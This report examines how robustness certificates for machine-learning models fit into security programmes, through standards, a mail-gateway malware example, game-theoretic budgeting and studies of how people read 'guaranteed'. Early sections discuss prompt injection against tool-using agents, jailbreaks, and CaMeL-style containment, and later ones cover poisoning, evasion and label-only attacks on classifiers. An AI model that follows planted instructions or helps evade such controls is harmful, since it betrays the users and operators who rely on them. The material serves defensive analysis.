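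Either error alone is harmless, since 0.56 is below 0.60 and 0.46 is below 0.52, but together they are not, because 0.56 is above 0.52. CAGE checks the worst score for every label that one mistake could have produced and approves the payment only if all of them pass. Here it sends the payment to a person for review. Certifying the label and the score separately would have missed the problem.

Certification is feasible here because a record has a few fields with clear units, so the neighbourhood is small and meaningful. When the rules exist as code, a check takes under a microsecond. Checking against the coded rules automatically cleared 57 per cent of decisions on payment data and 46 per cent on system-monitoring data. Versions that certify a learned approximation of the rules cleared 2 to 14 per cent.

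The guarantee holds only while errors in the records stay within the assumed limits. On the payment data, scores drifted by more than 0.10 once records were about ten seconds old, and wrong approvals rose from 1.8 to 7.1 per cent as the system accepted older records. CAGE doesn't certify resistance to prompt injection. Its check ignores free text, so planted instructions can't influence the verdict, but they can influence which action the agent proposes. In tests, CAGE and CaMeL each blocked a case that the other let through.

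### Which approach works better alongside other controls?

Certificates for prompts bound how much an attacker's text can change a model's answer. CaMeL and the tool-withdrawing monitor let the answer change but restrict what it can do. For an agent with tools, the second approach better suits an organisation that relies on several controls, because its guarantees concern tool calls, recipients and data, which other controls also deal with. These guarantees hold however long the malicious text is. They also don't depend on how well the model resists that text, so they can still hold after a model upgrade, unlike a certified accuracy.

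But system design protects only against outsiders. CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, so it doesn't prevent jailbreaks. It also doesn't ensure that a summary is accurate, and a reader may act on a poisoned one. Isolating the documents is therefore more relevant than restricting tools for a system that only answers questions.

Developers may also switch the restrictions off. Many useful agents choose each step after seeing the result of the last, which a fixed plan forbids. An organisation could use fixed plans only for agents that handle private data or money, and give more flexible agents only tools that can do little harm.

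Prompt certificates are harder to justify. Erase-and-check needs a manageable amount of compute against text added at the end of a prompt, but its guarantee does not cover fluent jailbreaks. Voting multiplies the compute needed for every request. The proxy method in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* is meant to reduce the compute needed for smoothing in language models too, but the certificates would still cover only small changes. Certificates are better used at narrow points in the system where the inputs are short and structured, as in CAGE, or where the operator can count the sources that an attacker might control.

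## How can certificates fit into an organisation's security programme?

Organisations that handle sensitive information usually have a set process for deciding which risks matter and what to do about them. ISO/IEC 27001:2022 and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) are two common guides to that process. Neither requires robustness certificates, but both include steps where certificates could be useful.

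### Identifying, measuring and treating risk

ISO/IEC 27001 requires an organisation to work through a repeating cycle.

1. Decide how much risk is acceptable.
2. Identify the risks to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of its information, and make someone responsible for each.
3. Estimate how likely each risk is and how much harm it would do, and compare the result with the acceptable level.
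4. Choose a treatment, and record which controls the organisation uses and why. The usual treatment is to add controls, but an organisation can also avoid the risky activity, share the risk through insurance, or accept it.
5. Monitor and audit the results, and repeat the assessment at planned intervals and after major changes.

The NIST framework is voluntary and divides similar work into four functions. Govern covers policies and responsibilities. Map covers describing the system, its setting and the people it could harm. Measure covers testing the system and tracking the results, and Manage covers deciding which risks to treat and whether to deploy the system.

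In the measuring step, certified accuracy gives an upper bound on how often an attacker with a stated perturbation budget can succeed. Estimates of how many attackers will try and how much harm a success would do must come from past incidents and from the people who run the business. In the treatment step, the organisation can send any input without a large enough certified radius to a fallback. It can also require a minimum certified accuracy before releasing a model.

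Someone has to choose those minimums. NIST's catalogue of attacks and defences, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST AI 100-2; Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), does not recommend how much risk to tolerate, because that depends heavily on the application.

### What the standards say about proofs of robustness

Vassilev and colleagues name three kinds of defence against adversarial examples that have held up against stronger attacks: adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification, which includes bound propagation. They say smoothing gives provable l2 robustness even at ImageNet scale, though typically for only some test inputs. They see significant potential in formal verification, but say it scales poorly, takes a lot of computing and supports only some network operations. They consider defending against adversarial examples an open problem because all three defences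 reduce accuracy.

Their catalogue also includes a study of real attacks, in which researchers examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking or blurring images, with no sign of the optimised noise that most certificates assume. Cropping or masking an image usually moves it far outside any certified l2 radius.

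A separate international standard, ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023), explains how to use formal methods (mathematical proof techniques) to assess neural networks from design through to operation. The user first states a property and the range of inputs over which it should hold. One such property is stability, which means the output stays the same or nearly the same across the range. A bound-propagation certificate is a direct proof of stability. Smoothing fits the standard less well because it relies on random sampling. The standard sets no radius or pass mark, so a supplier who claims to follow it still has to say what they proved and over which inputs.

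### The robustness duty in European law

Robustness will soon be a legal requirement for some systems. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples, poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, confidentiality attacks and model flaws (European Commission, *Article 15*). Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026, *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*).

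The duty does not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*.

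A certificate could help a provider show that it has addressed adversarial examples, but the article sets no radius or minimum certified accuracy. It leaves the Commission to encourage benchmarks and ways of measuring robustness. The Commission's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act*, a report on the draft law, states that the cybersecurity requirement applies to the AI system as a whole, so certifying one model within it could not be enough.

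Article 15 applies to software that screens job applicants, but it would normally not apply to a company's malware scanner, because the Act's recitals don't count components used solely for cybersecurity as safety components of critical infrastructure.

### NIST's draft controls for AI systems

NIST publishes a catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, and issues "overlays" that adapt it to particular uses. In January 2026 it released an annotated outline of an overlay for predictive AI, which covers models that classify or forecast. NIST (2026) states that organisations are not expected to deploy a model unless it meets quality metrics they have set themselves. It links this control to evasion attacks and suggests benchmarks for resilience against known types of attack. Certified accuracy would be a suitable metric, although NIST doesn't mention robustness certificates in the outline.

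Other controls in the outline are relevant because they protect the conditions a certificate depends on. They include limiting access to the model, checking software integrity, tracking where components come from, accepting inputs only from trusted sources and in approved formats, and failing safely.

The outline is far from final. NIST planned to publish a full draft for comment by mid-2026 and finish the series in 2027, but the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still offered only the January outline when NIST updated it on 20 October 2026. (The new name follows a September executive order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage.) Organisations may use whichever suggestions they like, so nobody outside the US government has to wait for the final version or follow it.

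### A worked example: malware scanning on a mail gateway

Suppose a company's mail gateway receives 100,000 programs a day as attachments, 100 of them malicious. It handles each one as follows.

1. Reject the message if the sender is on a block list.
2. Score the program with a random-deletion detector, which votes over 100 copies of the file that each keep 0.5 per cent of the bytes.
3. If five or more copies vote "malicious", quarantine the file for an analyst.
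4. If fewer do, and the sender is unfamiliar, open the file on an isolated computer and watch what it does.
5. Deliver whatever remains.

Ponte and colleagues measured three seconds per file on an ordinary processor, and at that speed the scoring needs about four processors. Certifying every arriving file would take about 4,000 copies of each and about 139 processors. It would also achieve little, because at this voting threshold a "harmless" verdict has a certified radius of at most 11 bytes.

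The company therefore certifies malware before release instead. It collects 1,000 malicious programs that first appeared after its training data ended and runs the model on the full 4,000 copies of each, which takes about 33 hours on one processor. A file counts as certified if the model would still label at least 15 per cent of its copies malicious after any 375 single-byte insertions, deletions or substitutions. This happens when the model labels nearly all copies of the unaltered file malicious.

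The 15 per cent figure leaves a margin because live scans use fewer copies. If 15 per cent of all possible copies vote "malicious", the chance that a live scan of 100 copies finds fewer than five such votes is below 1 in 2,000. Without the margin, the certified radius could reach 582 bytes, but at that distance only about 5 per cent of copies might still vote "malicious", and a live scan would then miss more than a third of those files.

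Suppose 960 of the 1,000 programs trigger an alarm when unaltered, and 800 are certified at 375 edits. Given the sample size, the company can be 99 per cent confident that at least 75 per cent of similar malware would also be certified at that level. It can then include three figures in its risk assessment.

| What attackers do | Malicious files a day that could get past the model |
|---|---|
| Send malware without adapting it to the model | About 4 |
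| Make up to 375 edits, chosen as cleverly as possible | At most 25 on average |
| Rewrite files freely | Up to 100 |

An ordinary accuracy test fills in only the first row. Testing with known attacks would give an estimate for the second row, but a better attack could exceed that estimate.

The company can get the same protection more simply for malware it already has on file, by comparing each arriving program with the known samples and blocking anything within 375 edits of one. Files within 375 edits of each other can't differ in length by more than 375 bytes, so few comparisons are necessary. The certificates add protection only because they also cover malware that nobody has catalogued, provided it resembles the test set.

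### Supporting the certificate's assumptions

The figure of 25 depends on assumptions that the detector can't enforce, so the company needs other controls to support them.

| Assumption | Control | If the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers make limited changes | Accept programs only from approved senders with valid digital signatures; open the rest on an isolated computer | The certificates are still true but don't apply to the attack |
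| The training data are clean | Record where each training file came from; filter out suspicious files | A hidden trigger may make the model pass malware |
| Nobody has modified the model | Restrict who can change it; check its digital fingerprint whenever it loads | The test results describe a model that is no longer running |
| Scores are secret | Send no verdicts or scores to outsiders; limit attachments per sender | Attackers find successful changes just outside the radius faster |

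The weakest of these assumptions is that attackers make only limited changes. Strangers can send any file they like, and most of the published attacks that Huang and colleagues tried went far beyond the certified radius. A digital signature helps because even a one-byte change to signed code normally invalidates it, but many legitimate programs have no signature and attackers sometimes steal signing keys. The isolated computer is therefore essential, and the company shouldn't let a file skip it just because the model's score looks safe.

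Training data are vulnerable to tampering because malware researchers collect samples from the public. Vassilev and colleagues describe how attackers can submit files to threat intelligence platforms, where antivirus signatures or other outside methods assign the labels. This lets them influence what the model learns without changing labels or breaking into a system. Defenders can record where each file came from and filter out training files that look unlike the rest.

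Certificates also help a little against poisoning, because they apply to the trained model, including anything it learned from poisoned data. If a malicious program is certified at 375 edits, an attacker cannot make the model classify it as harmless by inserting a trigger that takes 375 edits or fewer. A larger trigger could still work, and the release test would not reveal it.

The fingerprint should cover the model's weights, the deletion rate, the voting threshold and any processing that the gateway applies to a file beforehand, because all of these affect the result. NIST warns in its outline that minor configuration changes could significantly alter a predictive model's behaviour. Retraining matters even more, because Le and Cao found differences between networks trained from the same recipe. If a supplier updates the model automatically, the company has to repeat the release test after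 each update or stop relying on the old result.

Scores can leak unintentionally. Vassilev and colleagues mention researchers who evaded ProofPoint's email protection by training a copy of its model on the scores that the product wrote into message headers. Hiding the scores doesn't stop an attacker who can see which messages arrive, because some attacks need only the final label. These label-only attacks typically take fewer than 1,000 queries, but a stranger who sends several hundred programs in a week is easy to notice. Even if the secret gets out, the minimum of 375 edits for a certified file still holds.

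### Attacks that no evasion certificate covers

An evasion certificate concerns changes to a deployed model's input. Vassilev and colleagues list many other attacks on machine-learning systems, and the following would apply to the mail gateway.

- Poisoned training data can make the model worse at everything, or make it miss one particular family of malware.
- A supplier, or someone who has broken into the supplier's systems, can tamper with the model before delivery.
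- An energy-latency attack uses inputs that take an unusual amount of computing, such as files that slow the scanner until mail backs up.
- An attacker can copy the model through repeated queries.
- Privacy attacks can reveal whether a given file was in the training data, reconstruct parts of those data or infer their overall properties. This is a problem if the company trained the model on customers' documents.

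Many attackers avoid the model. They may send a link instead of an attachment, send a password-protected archive that the scanner can't open, or write from a colleague's stolen account. The company depends on web filtering, a rule about encrypted files, and strong login checks against these attacks.

### Certifying the data, the training and the model together

A model's security depends on much besides its response to small changes, so some researchers want to certify more than the model. *Rethinking Certification for Trustworthy Machine Learning-Based Applications* (Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues, 2023) proposes such a scheme. It uses "certification" in the business sense, in which an accredited laboratory collects evidence for a trusted authority.

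Traditional certification schemes check software whose behaviour is predictable. Anisetti and colleagues add separate checks of the training data, the training process and the finished model. For each check, they specify the property, what is examined and how to collect evidence. They tried the scheme on a malware detector that reads a computer's performance measurements, checking for robustness to attacks on the deployed model.

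| Part | Requirement | Finding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | No poisoned examples | A detection method flagged none | Pass |
| Training process | Randomized smoothing and adversarial training | The developers used neither | Fail |
| Model | Catches over 95% of malware altered to evade it | Caught none | Fail |

An authority could issue a certificate for each part or combine the results under rules fixed in advance. Anisetti and colleagues argue that the separate results help users understand a failure. They attribute the model's poor performance under attack, for example, to the lack of any hardening during training. That explanation is plausible, but results from a single detector can't establish it.

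The scheme needs to change before it can make much use of robustness certificates. Its process check looks for smoothing in the training code, but training with noise guarantees nothing unless the deployed model also takes a vote over noisy copies of each input. The model check relies on attacks, which can show that a model is weak but not that it is robust. An authority could keep using attacks to reject weak models quickly, then require a minimum certified detection rate from the rest. The checks on data and training would stay the same, because a certificate replaces neither.

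Anisetti and colleagues leave two problems for later work. Real applications chain several models together, and models change after release, so such certificates have to be updated with every change.

### What to record for an auditor

The ISO/IEC 27001 cycle works only if someone can later check what the organisation did and why. A useful record for the mail scanner might look like this.

| Item | Example entry |
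|---|---|
| Threat model | The sender can insert, delete or substitute up to 375 bytes of a malicious program, and can't alter the training data or the model |
| Not covered | Larger changes, encrypted files, links, poisoned data |
| Result | 800 of 1,000 malicious programs certified at 375 edits; at least 75% expected for similar malware, at 99% confidence |
| Confidence in each certificate | 99.9%, from 4,000 copies per file |
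| Model version | Fingerprint of the weights, deletion rate, voting threshold and number of live copies |
| Certifier | Program, version and number format |
| Test data | Source and dates of the samples, with confirmation that nobody used them in training or tuning |
| Abstentions | No certificate for 20% of test malware; the live detector always gives a verdict |
| False alarms | Share of the company's own harmless files that the detector flags |
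| Next test | After any change to the model or its settings, and every three months |

The 99.9 per cent confidence level applies to each certificate, so perhaps one of the 800 is false, which hardly affects the total. The 99 per cent level concerns how well the 1,000 samples represent similar malware, and it no longer holds if next month's malware is of a different kind. An auditor who saw only "99.9 per cent confidence" could easily think it described the whole system.

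For a system that abstains, the record should also give the abstention rate on live inputs.

Owotogbe and colleagues give a broader list of what robustness audits need. They drew 43 requirements from 74 studies and asked practitioners to rate them. The requirements most relevant to certificates are these:

- define the claim, the limits of the system, the kinds of disturbance and any exclusions
- record where the test data came from and their known weaknesses
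- document the evidence, the limitations and the risks that remain
- reassess when the data, users, attacks, model or deployment conditions change.

Practitioners supported the list, with 81 per cent of ratings in agreement. Two of their comments led to a 44th requirement, to identify the outside models, data and services that a system depends on and state how limited access to them weakens the audit's conclusion. This would matter greatly for a mail gateway that runs a supplier's model.

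The survey's 5,504 ratings are limited evidence for the requirements. Owotogbe and colleagues invited 1,720 people and kept 128 responses, and respondents could easily agree with a requirement such as documenting an audit's limitations. The researchers also acknowledge that nobody has yet tried the requirements in real audits.

An auditor who can only query the system has less information than one who can inspect the model's weights or the developers' records. An auditor must be able to query the base classifier to repeat a smoothing certificate, and needs the weights to repeat one based on bound propagation or Lipschitz limits. Someone who sees only the gateway's verdicts can attack the system but can't check any certificate, so the company should agree on auditors' access before it buys a model.

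### Do certificates risk becoming security theatre?

Security theatre is protection that makes people feel safer without making them much safer. Cullen and colleagues think certificates may currently provide more security theatre than actual security, mainly because of how researchers describe them. Words such as "certified" and "guaranteed" imply complete protection to anyone who has heard of adversarial examples. A team that believes its model is certifiably robust may see no need for other security measures, even though the certificate covers only one kind of attack.

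They draw a parallel with differential privacy, a mathematical method of limiting what published statistics reveal about any one person. Stronger privacy makes the data less useful, which tempts companies to be vague about how much protection they provide, and the guarantee can then become little more than advertising.

Cullen and colleagues accept that any improvement makes a model more secure, even if not completely secure, but warn that a false sense of security can make developers complacent and draw attention away from stronger, continuing measures. They also answer the argument that researchers can deal with wider use later because certificates are still tools for specialists, who understand the limits. The specialists' managers and customers may not understand them, they say, and may rely on certificates too much unless someone explains the limits.

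The reply about partial protection is correct but incomplete. In the mail example, the certificates show that attackers limited to 375 edits can get at most 25 files a day past the model, and no amount of testing with known attacks could establish that. But smoothing also made the malware detector that Huang and colleagues tested less accurate. If few attackers make small, carefully chosen edits, a certified detector could let more malware through than an ordinary one.

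Cullen and colleagues' answer depends on the prediction that people will relax their other precautions when they have a guarantee. The paper gives no example of an organisation doing this with certificates, and there may be none yet, since so few organisations use them. The worry is still credible, because even specialists can misread certificates, as Lorenz and colleagues did. User studies could show how buyers and managers interpret them.

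The danger is greatest when a certificate appears alone, for example as the word "certified" in a sales brochure. It is much smaller when the certificate appears in a record like the one above, beside a list of what it doesn't cover and the controls that cover those gaps. An organisation can also check whether it has weakened any other control because of a certificate. If the company stopped opening unfamiliar programs on an isolated computer because its scanner was certified, it would lose its main protection against attackers who rewrite their files, even though every certificate would still be true.

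## What research would settle how certificates should be used?

University researchers seldom see how a real organisation manages its security, and Cullen and colleagues warn that a result from one organisation might not hold in another. Companies could help with both problems by running certifiers in shadow mode, where they compute certificates for live inputs and record what the certificates would have changed, while existing controls make every decision. If several companies followed the same written plan, each could keep its data private and publish only the results. Comparing those results would indicate how far one company's experience applies elsewhere.

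Outsiders sometimes get to test such systems. *Two Can Play That Game* (2018) describes a red-team test, in which researchers played the attacker against a system that chooses which security alerts to inspect and was a candidate for deployment. The system held up against an attacker who chose the best response to its policy, but the researchers also found a weak assumption in its design that an attacker could exploit.

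Experiments with hired attackers are needed to learn how attackers would respond to certificates, because shadow mode changes nothing that attackers can see.

### Experiments with and without certificates

Suppose a research team builds four versions of the mail gateway described earlier. All four have the same yearly budget and false alarm rate, so a version that needs less computing leaves more money for analysts.

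| Version | Detector | How it uses certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | Not at all |
| Smoothed | Smoothed | Not at all |
| Release-tested | Smoothed | To choose and tune the detector before release |
| Live | Smoothed | As above, and to send files without a large enough radius to an isolated computer |

The hired attackers know each design in full, including the minimum radius. They may rewrite files, send links or flood the review queue. The team counts the malicious files delivered, the harmless files delayed and the hours the attackers needed.

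If the live version does best, organisations should certify inputs as they arrive. If the release-tested version does equally well, certifying before deployment is enough. If the ordinary version does best, the money is better spent on other controls. Comparing the smoothed and release-tested versions matters because smoothing can change how well a detector works even when nobody looks at a certificate.

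The team should also run every version for a period without attacks. *TARE* (2026), an audit of backdoor defences, shows why this is needed. None of the six papers it examined reported how much accuracy an unpoisoned model loses when the defence is applied. The papers report that their main defences reduce accuracy by 0.2 to 3.6 percentage points, but without that comparison a reader can't tell how much of the loss comes from removing the backdoor and how much from the defence itself.

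Smaller effects take more test files to detect. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in missed malware from 25 to 15 per cent, researchers need about 250 malicious files per version. Detecting a fall from 5 to 4 per cent takes about 6,700. Skilled attackers are harder to find than files, but several teams of them should attack each version because their abilities vary.

Nobody has yet run the full comparison for certificates. Ponte and colleagues' malware benchmark comes closest, but it tested detectors without the controls around them and didn't compute certified accuracy.

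### Game theory and the defender's budget

A game-theoretic model can cover many more ways of dividing a budget than an experiment can, because it calculates how a rational attacker would respond to each.

Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021), in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, model a defender who chooses between an ordinary classifier and a hardened one. The hardened classifier is more accurate on attacked inputs and less accurate on clean ones. Let Δacc be the accuracy it loses on clean inputs and Δrob the accuracy it gains on attacked inputs. If all mistakes cost the same, hardening pays only when the share of attacked inputs exceeds

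Δacc / (Δacc + Δrob).

Adversarial training reduced a well-known classifier's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 95.2 to 87.3 per cent, and it is worthwhile only if more than about 17 per cent of inputs are attacked. Samsinger and colleagues think the real share may be as low as 1 per cent, so a rational defender might leave the classifier undefended even though attackers always attack.

That conclusion assumes that all mistakes cost the same. If missing an attack costs 200 times as much as a mistake on a clean input, the 17 per cent threshold falls to about 0.1 per cent, the share of malicious files in the mail example. Computing costs raise the threshold. If every mistake costs 10 cents and smoothing adds 1 cent of computing per input, the threshold rises from 17 to nearly 40 per cent.

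The rule is hard to apply to certificates because it depends on the uncertified model's true accuracy under attack, which nobody knows. For example, Melis and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 models to withstand changes of up to 2/255. Their certified model is 79.2 per cent accurate on clean images and at least 65.1 per cent accurate under any attack within that limit. Their adversarially trained model is 88.7 per cent accurate on clean images and 72.4 per cent accurate under the strongest attacks tried, so it is the better choice if no stronger attack exists. If a new attack cut its accuracy to 40 per cent, the certified model would be better whenever attackers altered more than about 27 per cent of inputs. Researchers could estimate how likely such a drop is from how much past attacks lowered the measured robustness of older models.

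The same reasoning can show how much to spend on certificates compared with other controls. Suppose a successful malicious file costs a company $10,000 and earns the attacker the same amount. The company opens every file on an isolated computer, which catches half of the attacks. It can afford one more check per file, either a certified detector or a second isolated computer with different software. The certified detector catches 75 per cent of malware with small edits and, for simplicity, none that the attacker has rewritten. The second computer catches half of each kind. If the checks fail independently, the average loss per malicious file is as follows.

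| Extra check | Attacker makes small edits | Attacker rewrites the file |
|---|---|---|
| Certified detector | $1,250 | $5,000 |
| Second isolated computer | $2,500 | $2,500 |

If rewriting a file costs the attacker nothing, the company should buy the second computer, because the attacker would always rewrite files when facing the certified detector. If rewriting costs more than $3,750 per file, the attacker prefers small edits even against the certified detector, so the company should buy it.

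A mixture of those extremes is best. Suppose rewriting costs $1,000 per file, and the company sends a random quarter of files to the certified detector and the rest to the second computer. The attacker then earns an average of $2,188 per file from small edits and $2,125 from rewriting, after its cost. The attacker therefore makes small edits, and the company loses $2,188 per malicious file instead of $2,500. In this example, the best share of files to send to the certified detector is just under the cost of rewriting divided by $3,750.

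It would therefore be most useful to measure how much work an attacker needs to avoid the certificate altogether. Researchers could hire attackers and have them record their hours. For malware, the work may well be small, since most of the published attacks that Huang and colleagues tried changed files by far more than the certified radius.

Researchers can start from existing game-theoretic models. *What game are we playing?* (2018) uses a similar game in which each analyst independently stops an attack half the time. Its algorithm recovered the game's settings from the defender's placement of analysts alone, which could help researchers when companies won't share their risk assessments. *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2020) looks for pairs of attack and defence in which neither side can do better by changing alone. Neither paper models a defender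 choosing between certificates and other controls.

### How people understand "guaranteed"

Cullen and colleagues' warning about security theatre is a prediction about people, so researchers can test it. The closest precedent is differential privacy, a method of protecting personal data. If two datasets differ in one person's record, the probability of any given result from one must be at most e^ε times its probability from the other. At ε (epsilon) = 9, that factor is about 8,100. A smaller ε gives more privacy, but the number means little to most people.

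In central differential privacy, a company holds the true data and adds noise to what it publishes. In local differential privacy, each person's device adds noise before sending anything, so the person needn't trust the company.

*Towards Effective Differential Privacy Communication for Users' Data Sharing Decision and Comprehension* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants imagined they had installed a health app and decided which personal details to share with it.

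- With descriptions based on definitions, people agreed to share 54.0 per cent of the details with the app's server under central privacy and 49.7 per cent under local privacy, although the local kind protects them better.
- With descriptions that said whether the protection depended on trusting the company, the order reversed, to 52.6 per cent for central and 58.7 per cent for local.
- Across 14 descriptions, only 13 per cent of participants said theirs was hard to understand.

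In the last experiment, which tested what 540 people had understood, readers learned mainly what the text spelled out. Of those who read a definition, 19 to 26 per cent correctly answered a question about what an attacker could learn, compared with 77 to 87 per cent of those who read about the consequences. But only 14 to 20 per cent of this second group correctly answered a question about the loss of accuracy.

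Smart, Sood and Vaccaro (2022), in *Understanding Risks of Privacy Theater with Differential Privacy*, questioned whether more sharing is a good result, since a vague description might persuade people to accept weak protection. They asked people to share a year of browsing history covering 200 websites, and showed a progress bar that appeared to upload it. (They collected no browsing data and told participants so afterwards.)

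The first survey, of 365 people, compared four explanations. Participants believed they had understood, but on average answered about a third of the questions correctly. The second survey, of 308 people, combined three explanations with three strengths of privacy. The weakest setting changed about 2 of the 200 answers and the strongest about 98. Neither the explanation nor the strength had a significant effect on sharing, and 76 per cent of participants gave the same answer before and after reading about the protection. A larger repeat of the study also did not find the expected effect.

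This is mild evidence against the fear that guarantees make people careless, but it comes from people deciding about their own data, many of whom already had firm views. Someone choosing a malware scanner for an employer may have no such views and may rely more on the sales material.

A study could describe the same scanner to security staff and buyers, with each participant seeing one of four descriptions. One would not mention certificates, another would call the scanner "guaranteed robust", and a third would give a certified radius. The fourth would explain the consequences, for example that an attacker who edits up to 375 bytes gets at most a quarter of malicious files past the model, while one who rewrites files may get them all past. Participants would then say whether files that the scanner passes could skip the isolated computer. They would also answer questions such as whether a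 certified file might still be malicious.

If more people skipped the isolated computer after reading "guaranteed", that would be the first direct evidence for the security theatre argument, and suppliers should drop the word. If the wording made no difference, researchers could worry less about it. If people misunderstood even a description of the consequences, only specialists should use certificates, and suppliers should keep them out of sales material.

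Recruiting enough people would be difficult. Detecting a rise from 20 to 30 per cent takes about 290 people for each of the four descriptions, or 1,160 in all, whereas Owotogbe and colleagues surveyed only 128 practitioners. The study would need fewer people if each one judged several products.

Cullen and colleagues cite the privacy studies as models and name no equivalent for certificates, but certificate researchers could borrow from other privacy studies too. *What Are the Chances?* (2023) surveyed 963 people and measured whether they understood the risk, whether they felt they understood the guarantee, and how confident they were in deciding. *I need a better description* (Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles, 2021) found that real descriptions of differential privacy set people's expectations haphazardly and could mislead them. *Lessons Learned in Communicating Differential Privacy to Data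 Subjects* (Smart, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2023) advises stating the implications explicitly and concretely.

### Shared tests on realistic data

A buyer also needs to know which kind of certifier gives the most coverage for the money. The annual verification competition compares bound-propagation tools, but no shared test covers all three families of certifier. Cullen and colleagues say the usual research datasets have too little variety for the results to carry over to other data.

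The way a model divides its votes can change which certifier looks better, but only in tests with more than two classes. Suppose a smoothed model with σ = 0.5 gives its leading label 60 per cent of the votes. If a single rival gets the other 40 per cent, the smoothing formula gives a radius of about 0.13. If two rivals get 20 per cent each, a certifier that estimates the runner-up's share separately gives a radius of about 0.27, while a simpler one that assigns all the remaining votes to one rival still gives 0.13.

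The mapping of test samples that Cullen and colleagues suggest is called instance space analysis. Applied to certifiers, it could work like this:

1. Describe each test input by features such as its length, how the votes divide, and the distance to the nearest input with a different correct label.
2. Run every certifier on every input, and record the radius, computing time and memory.
3. Plot the inputs on a two-dimensional map, with similar inputs close together.
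4. Mark where each certifier does well.
5. Find the empty areas, and collect or generate inputs to fill them.

A company could place its own inputs on the map to see which certifiers suit them, without releasing any files. Companies whose inputs fall in the same area could expect similar results, which would ease the worry that findings don't transfer.

Researchers should mainly measure what share of inputs can be certified, within a given budget, against the changes attackers actually make. If fast certifiers cover most of a company's inputs, the company could realistically certify each input as it arrives. If they cover only inputs very different from those an attacker would send, certificates are better used to compare models before release. Researchers should also measure how much several certifiers cover together, since Cullen and colleagues point out that layering certificates for different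 kinds of change increases both coverage and cost.

### Open, checked code

How certificates should be used also depends on how often the software issues false ones. One false certificate among 1,000 barely affects a score computed before release, but a live system may act on that certificate alone.

Cullen and colleagues recommend following the example of OpenDP. It replaced privacy tools written for single tasks with a general open library, and its developers check both the code and the proofs behind it. They chose methods they could test and verify over the newest research results. Implementing privacy theory exposed problems that the theory had ignored, such as rounding errors and information leaking through a program's running time. Some of the researchers who attacked certifiers through rounding had earlier attacked privacy software in the same way.

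To test whether a shared library would help, researchers could plant known errors in several certifiers, including the flaws that Tobler and colleagues found, and count how many the library's checks catch. They could also ask programmers to certify the same model with and without the library, and compare the number of false certificates, the running time and the share of inputs certified. If the checked code is nearly as fast and certifies nearly as many inputs, live use would be easier to justify. So far, the verified certifier described earlier handles only simple fully connected networks.

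### How far does the privacy precedent go?

Guidance for buyers is the part of the differential privacy precedent that transfers best to robustness certificates. The draft of *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023) lists "privacy hazards", common mistakes that undermine a guarantee in practice. It advises using existing libraries because privacy software, like cryptography, is easy to get wrong. NIST published the final version, SP 800-226, in March 2025 to help organisations judge claims such as a vendor's promise that nobody can be re-identified.

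The draft arranges the parts of a privacy guarantee in a pyramid. According to Nextgov's *NIST issues guidance on a mathematical approach to data privacy* (2023), the base covers how an organisation collects and protects its data, including access control and whom it trusts. The middle covers the algorithms and their correctness, and ε is only the top. A pyramid for certificates could put the attacker's abilities and the model's security at the base, the certifier's correctness in the middle and the radius at the top. Near and Darais also warn that two guarantees with the same ε may not be comparable, for example if one protects a single record and the other protects everything a person contributed. Radii in different norms may not be comparable either.

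Certification could also borrow the practice of public disclosure from differential privacy. Apple at first kept its privacy parameter ε secret, and Smart and colleagues report that outside researchers reverse-engineered its software and found much weaker privacy than academics usually consider reasonable. One of the inventors of differential privacy then proposed a public register of the ε values companies use. A register for certified models could list the norm, radius, certified accuracy and test data without revealing the radius of any single input.

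In both fields, a guarantee about one part of a system can also mislead. *Sprinkle Differential Privacy on a Bit of Everything* (2026), which examines two encrypted search schemes, warns that adding differential privacy to a system may not give the protection people expect, because the guarantee may not match what the system needs.

Certificates lack other features of differential privacy. A differential privacy guarantee holds even against someone who knows every other record in the dataset, so a buyer who knows ε and whom it covers has most of what they need. A certificate holds only against attackers who make limited changes, so the buyer also needs evidence about attackers. Two releases with privacy values ε₁ and ε₂ also have a combined value of at most ε₁ + ε₂, but certified models don't combine so simply, as the cascades showed.

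Researchers defined differential privacy in 2006, and Apple, Google and the US Census Bureau were using it before NIST wrote its guidance. Robustness certificates have no comparable public deployments, so a guide written now would have to rely on laboratory results. Shadow trials could start to provide better evidence with relatively few resources.
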